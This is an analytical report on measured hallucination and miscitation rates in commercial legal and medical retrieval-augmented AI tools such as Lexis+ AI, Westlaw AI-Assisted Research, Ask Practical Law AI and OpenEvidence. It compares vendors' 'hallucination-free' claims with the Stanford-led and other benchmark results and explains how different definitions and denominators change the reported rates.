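# Measured hallucination and miscitation rates in retrieval-grounded legal and medical AI tools

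## How retrieval-grounded assistants work and what their sellers promised

A retrieval-grounded assistant answers questions by searching a chosen collection of documents and passing the results to a large language model, which writes an answer from them. A large language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and it produces text by predicting what comes next. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It appeals to lawyers and doctors because a chatbot working from its training alone sometimes invents court cases and medical references. Legal publishers began selling RAG assistants in 2023, and some used the phrase "hallucination-free" in their advertising.

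The meaning of that phrase depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led test of legal research tools, defines a hallucination as any answer that contains a false statement or falsely says that a source supports a statement. The sellers often meant something narrower. By the study's definition, the commercial tools it tested hallucinated on between a sixth and a third of questions.

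### Legal and medical sources

In the United States and other common-law countries, law comes from both legislatures and judges. A court that decides a case publishes an opinion, and later courts must follow certain earlier opinions, called precedent. Only the holding, which is what the court decided, is binding. A long opinion also contains the history of the dispute, both sides' arguments, summaries of older cases and passing remarks, all written in much the same style as the holding.

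A precedent binds only courts within the jurisdiction of the court that set it, meaning the territory and subject matter over which that court has authority. A ruling by the federal appeals court for Ohio and its neighbors, for example, does not bind a court in California. A higher court, or the same court later, can also overrule a precedent, but the old opinion stays in the database unchanged. Lawyers therefore use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case, such as LexisNexis's Shepard's or Westlaw's KeyCite.

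Even a citator gives only a rough signal, because one case may decide several points. WebWire's *Legal AI in 2027*, a press release by the chief AI officer of LexisNexis, gives the example of a decision on a defendant's right to a timely appeal. A later court declines to apply it because the prosecution had missed the deadline in the later case. The decision then carries a caution signal, although the later ruling may not affect the point a defendant would cite it for.

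Medical evidence, which has no equivalent of binding precedent, begins with primary studies such as clinical trials. Reviewers pool those studies, and professional bodies and health agencies use the results to write guidelines that recommend care for a given kind of patient. Guidelines differ between countries and change over time, so a real guideline may be out of date or meant for another country. Point-of-care references summarize the evidence and guidelines for clinicians to consult while treating patients. The best known is UpToDate, a collection of edited articles that more than three million healthcare providers use.

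### One question, step by step

One question Magesh and colleagues wrote for their test was "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" American courts used that standard to judge state abortion restrictions from 1992, under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, until the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. A good answer has to say that the standard no longer applies and that courts now review such laws under the federal Constitution using rational basis review, a much more lenient test.

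Before a user asks a question, the seller's software splits each document into passages, typically a few hundred words long. Short passages make the search more precise, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. But splitting can separate a rule from its qualification. An opinion may set out the undue burden test on one page and reject it ten pages later, and a passage from the first page won't include the rejection. Outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened. Magesh and colleagues note that the legal tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, but not the exact text that went to the model. When Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis assistant, answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines, the researchers could not establish whether the excerpt had lacked the key information or the model had failed to use it.

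**Turning text into something searchable.** The software needs a way to compare a question with millions of passages. Keyword search counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The other common method is embedding, in which a neural network converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training pushes texts of similar meaning toward similar directions. The same network converts the question, and the software measures how closely the two vectors align, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

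similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's vector. A value of 1 means they point the same way, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results.

Both methods measure resemblance, which is a poor guide to whether a legal source applies. Three decades of opinions discuss the undue burden standard in the words a questioner would use, but nearly all of them predate *Dobbs*. The wording of a question can also obscure its subject. Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence, and identifying it requires legal analysis before the search.

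When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by "Judge Luther A. Wilgarten", a judge who never existed, it produced *Luther v. Locke*, a real and obscure order by a different judge. They guess that the search matched on the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and on the word "judge", which occurs nine times in the order's roughly 900 words.

**Ranking.** The software sorts the candidate passages by score and keeps the best few. Some systems add a slower model that scores question and passage together, or filter the list by court and date. Keeping too few passages may leave out *Dobbs*, while keeping too many lets in passages that only look relevant. Experiments on general question answering have found that such distractors make answers worse. A legal ranking should also account for which court wrote the passage and whether the ruling still stands, which the passage itself may not state.

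The surviving passages go into the model's prompt along with the question and some instructions, often including one to rely only on the supplied text. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. It does help, since the tools they tested made fewer errors than GPT-4 working without documents. But the instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will rely only on the supplied text. The model still generates its answer from patterns learned in training, and if the training text overwhelmingly supported a general rule, the model may follow that rule even when a retrieved passage contains the exception. It can also misread a relevant passage, such as by attributing one party's argument to the court.

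Some systems have the model cite its sources as it writes, while others match finished sentences to documents afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool did the latter while suppressing citations to any case with a red KeyCite flag, which warns that the case is no longer good law on at least one point. That would explain why they kept finding statements that relied on overruled cases but had no citation. They reasonably consider this dangerous because it removes the source from the claims most likely to be false.

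Lexis+ AI's answer wrongly treated the old undue burden standard as current law. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that had a favorable symbol in the Shepard's citator. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Casey*.

### What a link can guarantee

A publisher that controls its own database can guarantee that a linked document exists. Before displaying a citation, the software looks it up in the index and drops it if nothing matches. This simple, reliable check catches wholly invented cases, the failure that first embarrassed lawyers in court. Software can also compare a quotation with the source text word for word.

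Looking up a cited document cannot settle whether it supports the sentence before the link, because that depends on what the two mean. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm's column on AI, a working link leaves open whether the source supports the sentence, whether it is still good law and whether it fits the record of the case. Magesh and colleagues imagine a tool that links to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in reply to every question. Because the case exists, all the tool's citations would be "hallucination-free" on the narrowest reading of the term.

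### The products

LexisNexis released Lexis+ AI to American customers in October 2023. The company says it draws on the full LexisNexis collection of case law, statutes, rules, agency decisions, treatises and practical guidance. LexisNexis renamed the product in February 2026, and its *Lexis+ with Protégé* product page now also lists news, web pages and the customer's own files as sources. This collection is considerably less selective than the one advertised at launch.

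Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, followed in November 2023 with Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. LawSites' *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023) reported that at launch the tool searched only primary law (cases, statutes and regulations). It also used the notes and classifications that Westlaw's editors add to those sources. Answers took 90 seconds to three minutes and came with footnotes.

Ask Practical Law AI launched in January 2024 with a much smaller library. It searches only Practical Law, a set of more than 90,000 guides and other resources that the company's attorney-editors write and maintain. The tool therefore retrieves an editor's description of a court's ruling instead of the ruling itself, and it has nothing to retrieve on points that no editor has covered.

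CoCounsel began at Casetext, a startup that Thomson Reuters agreed in 2023 to buy for $650 million. The original version paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with Casetext's database of case law, statutes, regulations and rules, and could also work on documents that the user uploaded. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes today's CoCounsel Legal as an agent, built with Anthropic's software, that plans a task in several steps and draws on Westlaw, Practical Law and a firm's own documents. Because the product has changed, error rates from 2024 cannot be assumed to apply to it.

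OpenEvidence, a medical assistant, is free to verified clinicians in the United States and Canada and earns its money from advertising. In *OpenEvidence*, a librarians' review, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) trace the tool's sources to public material from American health agencies and to licensing deals with publishers and organizations including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Wiley, the review publisher Cochrane and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which issues cancer guidelines. Some of the company's statements concern the text used to train its model rather than the text the tool searches when a doctor asks a question. The chief executive has confirmed that the model was trained on the full text of the *New England Journal*, but the reviewers found it unclear whether the same is true for the other deals.

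Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate Expert AI generates its answers from UpToDate's own articles. It differs from OpenEvidence much as a tool that searches Practical Law differs from one that searches the full Westlaw database. It uses material that editors have already summarized, while OpenEvidence searches a wider literature and summarizes it itself. Martyniuk and McNeil put a question about cervical screening to OpenEvidence's in-depth report feature twice, a month apart. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. The ordinary UpToDate article on the subject, which they used for comparison, had 74. A longer list is not necessarily better, but all clinicians who check the sources of an edited article see the same list.

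### The claims

Casetext made the strongest promise. Its 2023 post *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys* said that its engineers had instructed CoCounsel to answer from passages in the database or not at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". The mechanism was real, but it does not rule out hallucination, because a model can misstate a passage in its prompt.

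Thomson Reuters made inconsistent claims about its Westlaw tool. In the company's article *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, Westlaw product director Erik Lindberg described the plausible falsehoods that ChatGPT produces and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". The company also told users in the article to read the underlying documents. In February 2024 another executive said that RAG cut the tool's hallucinations "to nearly zero". Yet Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, whose account has held up best, had told reporters at the launch that "Hallucination-free is a relatively low bar", because an answer can contain nothing invented and still be wrong. The product's welcome page carried a warning that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies".

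LexisNexis's launch announcement promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" but claimed only to minimize the risk of invented content in general. A lawyer who read only the headlines would have missed this distinction and expected true answers. LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) ran under a headline about hallucination-free answers, and the company's own French announcement (LexisNexis, 2023) called the AI itself "sans hallucination".

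In 2024 Serena Wellen, a LexisNexis product executive, wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The launch announcement had already tied the phrase to linked citations. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen also conceded that some citations might appear without a link and told users to check those themselves. The guarantee therefore covered only the existence of linked documents.

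Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have since begun to sell tools, Deep Research Verify and Shepard's Verify, that are supposed to assess whether a cited authority supports the claim attached to it, which a link alone does not show. According to the LexisNexis release of November 2026, an invented case is easier to catch than a real one that is correctly cited and well summarized but whose holding does not support the argument. Thomson Reuters also now advertises "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which *The Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal Is Here* (Ashraf and Colbert, 2026) defines largely by process: grounding in verified content, citations that users can open, and reasoning they can inspect. Such a process is easier to deliver than correct answers, and promising it is probably more honest.

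OpenEvidence has made similar claims to doctors. A July 2025 press release offered "point-of-care answers grounded in the latest research, complete with references", and the company's website describes an "AI copilot" for high-stakes decisions. The statements that Martyniuk and McNeil quote do not include the phrase "hallucination-free". The chief executive, Daniel Nadler, has said that the product is a search engine rather than an "answer engine" and that it provides sources for every query. That description is not quite accurate, because the tool responds to a clinical question with a written summary and puts the references underneath.

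## What counts as a hallucination and how a rate is calculated

Whether the sellers' claims hold up depends partly on how testers count errors. Researchers have no agreed definition of a hallucination, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) observes that most papers on hallucination report a single rate that mixes different kinds of error. The choice of denominator matters about as much. In one test described below, the same 149 answers have an error rate of 1.5% when measured per claim and 20% when measured per answer.

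### The Stanford scheme

Magesh and colleagues graded each answer in two steps, starting with correctness. They counted an answer as correct if it was true and relevant to the question, incorrect if it contained any false statement, and a refusal if the tool declined to answer or wrote something true but irrelevant.

The graders then looked at the citations, but only in correct answers. An answer was grounded if applicable legal sources supported its key claims. It was ungrounded if a key claim had no citation, and misgrounded if a cited source did not support the claim or did not apply. In the overall label, correct and grounded answers counted as accurate, refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete, and incorrect or misgrounded answers as hallucinations.

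The researchers illustrate the labels with the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?" The Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) that it does. One of the sample answers cites *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which is about the warnings police must give suspects before questioning them.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
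| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

A lawyer who read the *Miranda* answer would understand the law correctly but could not use the citation in a brief. The scheme is more lenient toward the answer with no citation, on the grounds that it contains no false claim.

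Magesh and colleagues published the graders' written instructions with an early version of the study, and these cover some cases that the table leaves open. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, even if the statement was irrelevant to the question. A partial answer counted as correct if everything in it was true. A source could support a claim by citing another document that did. If one claim lacked a citation and another had a bad one, the graders chose the more serious label, misgrounded. The instructions also include a "fabricated" label for answers that cite a nonexistent source, but the published scheme has no separate category for these.

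Some of these choices raise the measured rate, such as failing a whole answer for one trivial falsehood, and others lower it, such as accepting partial answers. A citation to an overruled case counted as misgrounded, although the researchers concede that such a case might still help a lawyer begin a search. Because the graders did not check the citations in incorrect answers, the number of misgrounded answers understates how often the tools miscited their sources. For example, Lexis+ AI's answer about abortion law counts as incorrect, so its misleading link is not reflected in the misgrounded total.

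### What other definitions would count

Under the narrowest definition that sellers have used, an answer is a hallucination only if it cites a case that does not exist. The *Miranda* answer passes this test, and so does the flat denial that the right exists, because it cites nothing. The tool that always links to *Brown v. Board of Education* would pass every time, but it would fail on nearly every question it answered under the Stanford scheme, because an answer about bankruptcy deadlines, for example, would be either false or misgrounded. Magesh and colleagues call the narrow result "plainly irrational". They are right if the definition is used to measure reliability, but it is still useful for measuring fabrication separately.

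Thomson Reuters executives used the word "hallucination" in at least two ways within a few months. In December 2023, one defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". In the February 2024 interview containing the claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations, an executive appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. If so, the claim was much weaker than it sounded.

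Computer scientists often use a third definition, under which a hallucination is an answer that is unfaithful to the text the model received. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this definition to research on machine translation, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied the word to any statement the source document did not support, even a true one. Later work extended it to false statements about the world in general.

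Definitions of hallucination can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge would probably accept it.

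They propose that every test should specify what it treats as the truth, W, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources, P. An answer y to a question x is then a hallucination if, for at least one claim c in the answer,

T(x, c) = false

where the function T uses W and P to label each claim true, false or unknown. Suppose a tool asked about the undue burden standard retrieves only opinions that predate *Dobbs*. If W is the retrieved text, an answer that treats the standard as current law is true. If W is the law in force, the same answer is false.

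Magesh and colleagues judge answers against the law in force. If the software retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it faithfully, they still call the answer misgrounded. That is the right standard for testing a product lawyers will rely on, because what the search returned won't matter to a court. Measuring faithfulness to the retrieved text is more useful to engineers, who need to know whether the search or the model caused the error.

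### Queries, answers and claims

Suppose a tool receives 100 questions, declines 60, answers 20 accurately and hallucinates on 20. Its hallucination rate is 20% of all queries but 50% of the answers it gave. A developer can lower the first figure by making the tool decline more often, without making its answers more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the Stanford questions, and partly for that reason Magesh and colleagues report the tool's hallucination rate both ways.

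Both figures are answer-level rates, in which one false sentence counts against the whole answer. This puts long answers at a disadvantage because they contain more statements that could be wrong. Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words per answer and Lexis+ AI averaged 219, which probably accounts for some of the difference between their rates.

A claim-level rate is the number of bad claims divided by the total number of claims. A person or program must first split each answer into separate claims, and mistakes in the splitting affect the rate. For example, Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true", because a cautious answer would then look false.

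### Eight systems measured both ways

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, calculated both rates for the same answers. They tested eight RAG systems, all research systems rather than commercial products. Each paired one of two search methods, BM25 (which matches keywords) or E5 (which uses embeddings), with one of four language models: GPT-4, GPT-5, and two with freely available weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each system answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Each searched a single legal text, which avoids most of the problems of overruled cases and competing courts.

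The 317 questions come from the same researchers' benchmark, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the two legal texts, and one legal expert reviewed them. RefChecker, a program that also runs on GPT-4, split the systems' answers into claims and compared each claim with the texts. In the main measure, a claim counted as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it.

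This is much closer to the faithfulness definition than to the Stanford one. When GPT-5 answered GDPR questions using BM25, the reference answers supported 49.6% of its claims. Only the retrieved passages supported another 48.9%, and neither source supported the remaining 1.5%. The benchmark paper counts the 48.9% as incorrect, and Das and colleagues take it as evidence that models misread or over-generalize from relevant passages. That seems too harsh, because the system made nearly 18 claims per answer and many were presumably true details that the reference answer left out. But some may have come from provisions that did not apply, and the 1.5% figure excludes those.

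### From claims to answers

A small claim-level rate can produce a large answer-level rate. Let p be the chance that a claim is bad, and suppose the n claims in an answer are independent of each other. The chance that all of them are sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, p was 0.015 and the average answer contained 17.9 claims. The formula gives 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%, while Das and colleagues observed errors in 20.1% of answers. The table applies the same calculation to three other systems on the GDPR questions.

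| System | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate from formula | Answer-level rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 29% | 20.1% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |

Three of these systems have the same answer-level rate, although claims from two of them were at least twice as likely to be bad as claims from the third, GPT-5 with BM25. GPT-5's answers were longer, which offset its lower rate of bad claims.

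The formula is an approximation, and it usually gives too high a figure because errors cluster. An error about one provision may lead to several unsupported claims in the same answer, which leaves more of the other answers free of errors. GPT-5 with BM25 made 51 unsupported claims about the GDPR, spread over 30 answers. If those claims had been distributed randomly among all 149 answers, about seven would have contained two or more, but 15 did. Differences in length explain part of this, since longer answers have more room for errors.

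The formula gives a slightly low result for GPT-4 because the published claim-level rate is an average of each answer's own rate, which gives a bad claim in a short answer more weight than one in a long answer. Dividing GPT-4's 33 bad claims by its total of roughly 1,030 claims gives a rate of 3.2% instead of 3.0%. With that rate, the formula gives 20%.

A seller who quoted GPT-5's claim-level rate of 1.5% and a critic who quoted its answer-level rate of 20% could therefore both be accurate. The answer-level rate is more relevant to a lawyer who plans to rely on a whole answer. The claim-level rate is more useful for estimating the work of checking, because at 1.5% a reader would have to verify about 67 claims to find one bad one.

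To test whether the results held for other questions, Das and colleagues had an outside legal expert write 142 more and ran six of the eight systems on them. On the new GDPR questions, GPT-5 with BM25 averaged only 5.2 claims per answer, and its claim-level rate rose from 1.5% to 7.2%, while its answer-level rate rose slightly, from 20.1% to 22.5%. On the civil code, its answer-level rate rose from 8.3%, the best of the eight systems, to 33.8%, which tied for second worst of six. GPT-4 with E5 did best on the new questions, with 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. The researchers conclude that their findings generalize. The Llama systems did perform poorly again, but the ranking of the top systems changed.

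### Unsupported and contradicted claims

The main rates include both claims that the texts contradict and claims that the texts do not mention. An unmentioned claim may be true. Liu and colleagues would label it unknown rather than automatically call it a hallucination.

Das and colleagues also report stricter rates that count only contradictions. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, the share of bad answers falls from 36.2% to 5.3%. But the software missed most contradictions when its labels were compared with an expert's, so the lower rate is not reassuring. Across 453 GDPR claims, it caught one of the seven contradictions the expert found and wrongly flagged about 37 other claims. On the civil code, it caught eight of 24.

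Some of the strict rates, which count only contradictions, are also higher than the main rates that should include them. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict claim-level rate is 6.1% and the main rate is 1.2%, which is impossible under the stated definitions. The strict rates deserve very little weight. The main rates are more reliable but probably include some false alarms, because the software marked as supported only 73% of the GDPR claims that the expert considered supported.

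### Questions with a false premise

Scoring also affects which questions look hardest. A false-premise question contains a mistake that a good answer should correct. For example, one GDPR question asks how the law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which the law does not require. The benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, and results on them vary widely. GPT-5 with BM25 made no errors on them, while Mixtral with BM25 made errors in all five of its civil code answers.

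The expert's set is more informative, with 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR alone. All six systems made errors more often on these than on general GDPR questions. GPT-5 with BM25, for example, had an error rate of 30.8% on the false-premise questions and 15.6% on the general ones. On the civil code, four of the six systems did worse on false-premise questions and two did slightly better.

In the Stanford test, by contrast, accuracy was highest on false-premise questions. The grading rules may explain some of the difference. Magesh and colleagues accepted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as a correct reply to a false-premise question, but counted it as a refusal on other questions. Several of their premises were also absurd, such as that a pedestrian could commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for a solar panel. A tool that found no case on that point could be marked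 correct just by saying so.

### Whether graders agree

The Stanford rates depend on human judgment, so the researchers tested whether another person would assign the same labels. Each answer had been labeled by one of three graders. A fourth then graded a random sample of 48 answers, using only the written instructions and without seeing the earlier labels. The fourth grader chose the same overall label for 41 of the 48 (85.4%).

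Two people choosing among three labels will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77. With observed agreement of 85.4%, this implies chance agreement of about 37%, since (0.854 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.77. The graders therefore achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over chance.

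That level of agreement is good for complicated legal answers, and it is enough to support large differences between tools. It is weaker evidence for gaps of a few percentage points, particularly because a sample of 48 is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 73% to 93%. In a later round, Magesh and colleagues rechecked every answer they had labeled a hallucination and got nearly the same results, with the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI moving from 19% to 20%. High agreement shows that graders can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules are right. A practicing lawyer might still object to some of them, such as the treatment of overruled cases. The benchmark by Das and colleagues has no comparable agreement figure because only one expert checked it.

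## Error rates measured in commercial legal research assistants

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues applied their grading scheme to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They released a preprint that May and a journal version in 2025. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters disputed the results. In 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested other legal research tools and gave them much higher scores, but LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part.

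### The Stanford test

The Stanford-led team asked 202 questions in four categories.

| Category | Questions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice bar exam problems, well-known rules and doctrines, how one Supreme Court decision treated another |
| Jurisdiction or time | 70 | Issues that divide the federal appeals courts, recent changes in the law, local court rules |
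| False premise | 22 | Requests for cases that support a false or absurd proposition |
| Factual recall | 30 | The year, author or citation of a case |

Twenty questions came from a bar exam course and 20 from LegalBench, a public set of legal tests for AI. The researchers wrote or adapted the other 162. Ten questions about legal doctrines appeared twice, the second time after an irrelevant definition that the tool should ignore.

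The team preregistered the questions on March 22, 2024, filing the list publicly before running the test so that they couldn't keep only the questions that the tools got wrong. They had already tried one question, about the undue burden standard, and they later reworded a few others. Leaving out the reworded questions did not substantially change the hallucination rates.

The researchers ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between March 22 and April 22, and on Westlaw's tool between May 23 and 27. The legal publishers restrict automated access, so the researchers had to paste each question into a new chat. They then graded every answer by hand.

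GPT-4, the baseline, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. It had no documents to consult and was instructed to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of retrieval, because these instructions pushed GPT-4 to give definite answers and citations it could not look up.

### Results by tool

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of hallucinated plus accurate |
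|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column leaves out incomplete responses, so Westlaw's figure is 33 / (33 + 42), or 44%. The published figures vary slightly. The journal article gives Westlaw's accuracy as both 41% and 42%, and *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts Westlaw's hallucination rate above 34%.

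Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI tie for the lowest hallucination rate across all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI has the highest rate when incomplete responses are excluded. Both tools hallucinated on about 34 of the 202 questions, while Lexis+ AI gave about 131 accurate answers and Ask Practical Law AI gave about 40. For a lawyer deciding whether to trust an answer they have received, the rate in the last column is the more useful one.

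Those shares somewhat overestimate the rates for all answers, because the incomplete group includes correct answers without citations as well as refusals. The overestimate is probably small for Ask Practical Law AI, since the first version of the study described the tool's 62% as refusals.

The samples also leave a wide margin of error. Ask Practical Law AI gave only about 74 accurate or hallucinated answers, so a 95% confidence interval around its 46% runs from roughly 35% to 57%. Westlaw's runs from about 36% to 52%. These intervals overlap too much to tell which of the two is worse, but Lexis+ AI, at about 15% to 27%, did better than both. Magesh and colleagues also found that direct responses from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than those from GPT-4.

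Hallucination rates were high on general research questions, including the bar exam problems, and slightly higher on questions about a particular jurisdiction or time.

### What a small collection did to refusals

Ask Practical Law AI declined so often largely because its library did not contain the answers. Practical Law's guides would not normally record, for example, who wrote a New York trial court's opinion in 1970. Emily Colbert, the executive in charge of Practical Law, explained in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that the company had designed the tool to decline questions unrelated to its content, including many of those in the study.

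This is a fair defense of the refusals. When a tool finds nothing on a subject and reports that, the user loses a minute and can then search elsewhere. The Stanford label "incomplete" covers both sensible refusals and failures to find something that was in the library.

But the defense does not apply to the answers Ask Practical Law AI did give, which were hallucinated almost as often as they were accurate. This is surprising because a tool that draws on edited material and declines most questions should be left with the ones it can handle. One possible reason is that the closest match in a small library may be an article about a related but different subject. The model can also misread a relevant article. The tool treated the undue burden standard as current law, although all three articles it cited discussed the overruling of *Casey*. Magesh and colleagues identified a reasoning error as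 a cause in 49% of the tool's hallucinations and poor retrieval in 34%, with some overlap.

The small collection therefore reduced wrong answers mainly because the tool answered fewer questions. Lexis+ AI had a much larger and less selective collection and was more reliable when it answered. But the two products differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of collection size.

### How much length explains

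Magesh and colleagues suggest that the length of Westlaw's answers (350 words on average, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI) helps explain its high rate. A rough calculation shows how much it could explain. Suppose every word carries the same independent risk of error, and take that risk from Lexis+ AI, which hallucinated in 21% of its accurate and hallucinated answers. If its answers had been as long as Westlaw's, the expected rate would be

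1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 31%

Westlaw's actual figure was 44%. On these assumptions, length accounts for a little under half of the 23-point gap, and probably less, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave the shortest answers but did no better than Westlaw's tool, which is another reason to doubt length as an explanation.

Reasoning errors probably account for much of the remainder. The researchers found a reasoning error behind 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's search often returned relevant material that the model then misread. The longer answers also give a lawyer more statements and citations to check.

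### The sellers' objections

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's tool and compared Lexis+ AI, which searches case law, with Ask Practical Law AI, which does not. It reported that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI 18%. LexisNexis publicized this ranking in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, although one of its executives disputed the study's hallucination rate.

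Critics rightly called the comparison unfair. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations, which the researchers had quoted against Thomson Reuters, was about the product they had not tested. Greg Lambert, an executive at the law firm Jackson Walker, tried one of the study's examples on Westlaw's tool, asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the premise, but Westlaw's tool correctly replied that she did not dissent.

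Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of the researchers, answered that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. Ho saw this as an example of the study's larger complaint, that outsiders cannot reliably check these products. Lambert later objected, in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, that the company had not released the tool to any academic institution and so had not singled out Stanford. If so, no university could test a product that law firms were already buying. The two sides still disagree about when the company granted access. Colbert wrote that it did so in the days before publication, while the researchers say it did so after the first release.

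LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that in the retest, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool was accurate more often than Ask Practical Law AI had been, but hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters then published a reply by Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management. Dahn reported about 90% accuracy in internal tests on hundreds of real-world questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested the researchers had found more errors because they used kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

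The treatment of incomplete answers can explain only part of the gap between 42% and 90%. If every incomplete response from Westlaw's tool had counted as accurate, its Stanford score would still have been only 67%. The remaining difference must come from the questions, the grading of errors, or both, and Dahn's reply did not include the questions or the graded answers. In August 2024, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) reported that customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions. Even at the company's own figure of 90% accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate.

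Jeffrey Pfeifer, chief product officer of LexisNexis, told LawSites that the researchers had never contacted the company, that they defined hallucination broadly, and that an internal analysis had found a much lower rate. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April, just after the test ended. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results do not apply to that version, and they had noticed the tool's answers changing even during the test.

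The researchers and the sellers agree that the questions were not a sample of daily use, and only the sellers know what customers ask. Thomson Reuters (2025) later argued that a firm should test AI on a mix of questions that matches its own work. Magesh and colleagues wrote that they had chosen difficult questions because lawyers most need research on those, and because the sellers had claimed to have solved the problem of hallucination.

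The Stanford rates are therefore good evidence against claims of near-zero hallucinations, but they are a poor guide to how many errors a particular firm will see. It is less clear that they exaggerate the problem, because the strangest questions, such as those about a nonexistent judge or stolen sunlight, belonged to the category in which the tools were most accurate. Dropping that category would have made the overall results worse.

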